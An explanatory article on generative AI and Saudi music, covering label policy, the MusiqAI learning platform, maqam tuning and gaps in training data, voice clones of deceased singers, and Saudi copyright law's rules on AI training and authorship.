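MDLBEAST Records, a Saudi label launched in 2020, belongs to the company behind the Soundstorm festival. Its artists include Cosmicat and Dish Dash. Matthew Dicks, its executive director of music and talent, told Arab News in March 2025 that AI was useful for "generating a first beat, a musical bar, or a legitimate sample". He called copying, ripping or replicating other people's work "strictly unacceptable".

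A first beat is part of the composition, so Dicks allows more than Mutscore would. Lun might agree with him, as long as the artist then makes something original. But Dicks described at what stage artists may use AI without saying how much of its output they may keep. A producer could generate a four-bar loop, build a track around it and release it with the loop unchanged.

It is also hard to tell whether a generated beat is "legitimate". The label can clear a sample from an old record by finding the owner and asking, but a generated beat has no single owner. The label would instead have to know how the generator's developer got its training data. It could avoid most of this difficulty by allowing only licensed generators.

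In late 2024 the Music Commission launched MusiqAI, an online platform that teaches Arab and Western instruments, including the oud (a fretless lute), the qanun (a plucked zither), piano and guitar. It uses AI to give students feedback as they play and to adapt their lesson plans, and students can earn certificates. The name can also mean "My Music" in Arabic, according to Arab News' *Saudi Music Commission launches self-learn digital platform for budding musicians*.

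MusiqAI hardly competes with Suno, although Arab News contrasts the two. MusiqAI is supposed to teach people to play music, while Suno supplies songs to people who can't. Lurelin's objection is to generative AI, so it doesn't necessarily apply to software that only listens to a student and corrects mistakes.

There is no good evidence yet that MusiqAI works. The Music Commission doesn't appear to have published how many people use it, how many finish a course or how well they play afterwards. It is also unclear how much of the teaching the AI does. The launch reports, including Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia launches digital platform for music education*, draw on the commission's announcement and describe mostly video courses.

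Automated feedback is harder for the oud than for the piano. Feedback software typically estimates the pitch and timing of each note and compares them with the lesson. An oud player can press the string at any point, and many notes in Arabic music lie between two piano keys. Software that rounded every note to the nearest key would mark a good student as out of tune. A platform that teaches the oud has to solve this problem, and MusiqAI may have done so.

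### Notes between the piano keys

Much Arabic music uses maqam, a system of melodic modes. A piano divides the octave into 12 equal semitones, and a cent is one hundredth of a semitone. In a minor scale starting on C, the third note is E flat, 300 cents above C. In a major scale, it is E, 400 cents above C. In the maqam Rast, the third note is roughly 350 cents above the first, though its exact pitch varies with the region, the performer and the melody.

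Software limited to piano notes has to move that note up or down, which makes Rast sound like a major or minor scale. A pianist can play some other modes, including Ajam, which is close to the major scale, and Nahawand, which is close to the minor.

In addition to a scale, a maqam has conventions about where a melody begins, which notes it rests on and which other modes it may move into. A generator that breaks these conventions could get every pitch right and still produce a melody that sounds wrong to an experienced listener.

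Generators learn such conventions from examples, but researchers have found little non-Western music in the collections that generators use. *Missing Melodies* (2024), by Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, analysed more than a million hours of audio from datasets used in AI music research and found that 14.6 per cent was music from the Global South. *Music for All* (2025), by Mehta and other colleagues, put the share of non-Western genres at 5.7 per cent. The papers use different categories, which may explain much of the gap. Both categories include many traditions besides Arabic music, so the Arabic share must be smaller still.

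These are research collections, however. Suno trained its earlier versions on music from across the open internet, which includes many Arabic songs. The Arabic share of Suno's training music is unknown and could be higher than in the research collections.

The format of the data matters too. About half the papers reviewed for *Missing Melodies* dealt with music stored as lists of notes, usually MIDI, rather than as sound. MIDI gives each piano key a number. The third note of Rast has no number, so the file needs an extra instruction to bend the pitch, and a dataset that keeps only the numbers loses the note.

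Generators that work with sound, such as Suno, don't have this limit and can in principle produce any pitch, but they still need enough examples with useful descriptions. The label "Arabic" alone doesn't help the training software distinguish Rast from Nahawand.

*Music for All* also gave two existing generators extra training on small collections of Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam, a relative of the Arabic system. The results were promising, but the paper concluded that adapting a generator with so little data was difficult. This suggests that generators could learn maqam from more data. However, Turkish musicians tune some of the same intervals differently, so a generator that had mastered Turkish makam might still play Rast in a way that sounds foreign to listeners in Jeddah.

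Arabic lyrics are also hard to sing correctly from text because written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels. The letters k-t-b, for example, can mean "he wrote" or "books". A generator that sings typed lyrics may choose the wrong vowels, and the right pronunciation may depend on whether the song is in a Saudi or an Egyptian dialect. Users can remove some of the ambiguity by typing the vowel marks. Keena, an artist interviewed by Issa, thinks Arabic has so many dialects and tones that "no algorithm can truly replicate human expression", but this is an opinion rather than a test result.

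### Weaker imitation and pressure towards Western forms

If generators handle maqam badly, Saudi musicians have some protection. Listeners who know the tradition should find it easier to spot an imitation of a great oud player, and anyone who needs traditional music that sounds convincing still has to hire people who can play it. The protection is weaker for a dance track or a ballad in Nahawand, and it will shrink as developers collect better data.

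The same weakness could push Saudi musicians towards Western forms. Suppose Reem, a producer in Dammam, asks a generator for an opening melody and gets one in a minor scale with ordinary chords. She wanted Rast, but her deadline is tomorrow, so she writes the rest of the song around it. The chords then make it difficult to return to Rast. Rast on C has a note halfway between E flat and E, which clashes with both C minor and C major, so her singer will probably adjust to the chords.

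One such song does no harm, but if thousands of producers do the same, fewer new songs will use Rast, and developers will have fewer recent examples of it to train the next generator on. This worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether it is happening.

Arab musicians have adopted Western instruments before without giving up maqam, which is some reason for optimism. The Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum had an electric guitar in her orchestra for "Enta Omri" in 1964, and manufacturers later sold keyboards that players could retune to the notes between the keys. Those musicians knew which notes were missing, but a beginner who learned mainly from an AI generator might not. This is a more specific version of El Fuego's fear that musicians will lose their skills. MusiqAI's oud and qanun lessons could help if they teach students to hear when those notes are missing.

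Arab News quoted three musicians in August 2026, but no players of traditional instruments, who would have the most to say about this. Its 2025 articles add a few more people, including a filmmaker and an automation expert at IBM. Their arguments deserve attention on their merits, but so few people, all chosen by one newspaper, cannot represent the country's musicians.

### Talal Maddah and Umm Kulthum

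Talal Maddah, one of Saudi Arabia's best-loved singers and composers, died in 2000. Arab News' *How AI is transforming music and preserving legends* (2025) describes how the music designer Nasser Al-Ojan used AI to re-create Maddah's voice for the wedding of Maddah's daughter, Nagham. She had planned to walk down the aisle to instrumental music, but Al-Ojan suggested that her father should somehow be present.

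Al-Ojan isolated Maddah's voice from 59 songs. He chose passages across the singer's whole range so the voice clone would move between high and low notes as Maddah had. The process took 48 hours and produced a version of one of Maddah's songs with Nagham's name in it.

Few uses of a voice clone are as sympathetic as this one, because Maddah's daughter Nagham wanted it and knew what she was hearing. But Maddah himself never had the chance to agree, and the musician Atheer Al-Amoudi told the newspaper that with a dead singer "you can't help but wonder how that singer would feel about it". Nagham's consent also covered only one song on one occasion. A label that wanted to release an album in her father's voice would need to ask her again, as well as his other heirs.

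A re-creation of Umm Kulthum's voice had a much worse reception. In 2023 the Egyptian composer Amr Mostafa posted part of a new song with an AI imitation of the singer, who died in 1975. Mohsen Gaber, a producer with rights to her songs, threatened legal action.

Al-Ojan altered a song that Maddah had chosen to sing, whereas Mostafa offered the public a new performance, attributed to Umm Kulthum, of a song she had never heard. Al-Amoudi thinks anyone who replicates an artist needs consent "or at least a disclaimer". A disclaimer would have done little for Mostafa, because everyone knew that Umm Kulthum was dead and the complaint was about permission rather than deception.

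Gaber's objection also shows that people outside a singer's family may claim a say in how her voice is used. A producer can own rights in her catalogue but know no better than her relatives what she would have agreed to sing. If the producer and the relatives disagreed about whether to allow a voice clone, family consent alone would not settle the dispute.

### What Saudi copyright law says

Saudi Arabia has replaced its 2003 copyright statute with a new law, which is expected to take effect on 12 August 2026 (Trowers & Hamlins, 2026). The law gives authors moral rights that never expire, including the right to object to a distortion of their work. After an author dies, the heirs manage these rights (A&O Shearman, *Saudi Arabia's new Copyright Law*, 2026). Maddah's heirs could therefore object if someone distorted a song he composed, but this right doesn't give them control of his voice,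 which someone could clone to sing somebody else's song. Performers also have moral rights, but the law leaves the details to its implementing regulations.

The new law doesn't specify who owns AI-generated music. Gowling WLG (2026) expects that purely AI-generated work would have no copyright. The Saudi Authority for Intellectual Property took the same view in non-binding guidelines from June 2025, which interpret the older law. But according to Saba IP, the authority would consider protecting work that reflects enough human creativity, for example through detailed prompts and repeated modifications. The US Copyright Office does not accept prompting alone as grounds for copyright. Someone who spent days refining a song in Suno might therefore have a stronger claim to it in Saudi Arabia than in the US.

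The new law may also help such a person because it presumes that whoever's name appears on a work is its author, unless valid evidence proves otherwise. If Malik put his name on a fully AI-generated track and a rival copied it, the rival would have to show that Malik had not written it.

In September 2025 the Saudi authority fined someone SAR 9,000 (about $2,400) under the old law for altering another person's photograph with an AI tool and publishing it without permission. The IPKat's *Adapting the old to the bold* (2025) calls this the first publicly known fine of its kind in the country. The same reasoning could apply to someone who altered a singer's recording. The maximum fine is now SAR 1 million, and a court can also impose up to a year in prison.

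The law is more generous to AI developers. Article 26 lets them copy works to develop AI products and algorithms without the owner's permission and without payment. A&O Shearman list five conditions:

- Someone has lawfully published the work.
- The developer lawfully obtained ownership of the original copy.
- The developer copies no more than the purpose requires.
- The use does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work.
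- The use does not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests.

The second condition could matter a great deal for music. Streaming subscribers don't own copies of the songs, so a developer might have to buy downloads or discs, and some recent songs may exist only as streams. Saving songs from YouTube, as Suno did, would be hard to defend. Rights holders can also use the fourth condition to argue that selling training licences is now part of normal exploitation.

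Article 26 does not make clear whether developers can rely on it for commercial products, or whether a generated song that resembles the training data infringes copyright. The implementing regulations may answer these questions. On 31 July 2026, Akhbaar24's *اعتماد قواعد جديدة لتسوية مخالفات حقوق المؤلف* reported that the authority had adopted rules that include controls on using works in AI applications.

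The Music Commission has presented the law as good for musicians, saying in *New copyright law strengthens Saudi music sector* (Jambi, 2026) that clearer rights will help sustain creators' incomes. Parts of the law support this. It gives performers and record producers clearly defined rights and provides a basis for collecting societies, which could gather royalties for Saudi musicians as GEMA does in Germany. But GEMA can press Suno to pay because the Munich court found that training required permission. A Saudi society would have less bargaining power if developers could train for free.

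Songs made with an AI generator that was lawfully trained under Article 26's exception could also be ineligible for the Official Saudi Arabia Chart, because IFPI's principles require AI services to be authorised as well as lawful. The labels would not have authorised such a generator, so a Saudi singer who used it for just one backing part might not qualify.

The exception might help correct the shortage of Arabic music in training data. A developer in Riyadh could buy thousands of recordings of Saudi singers and, if the law covers commercial products, build a generator that plays Rast properly without asking or paying any of them. Reem would have a much better tool, but it would also be better at imitating the musicians it was trained on. Until then, they had some protection because generators had been trained on so little of their music.
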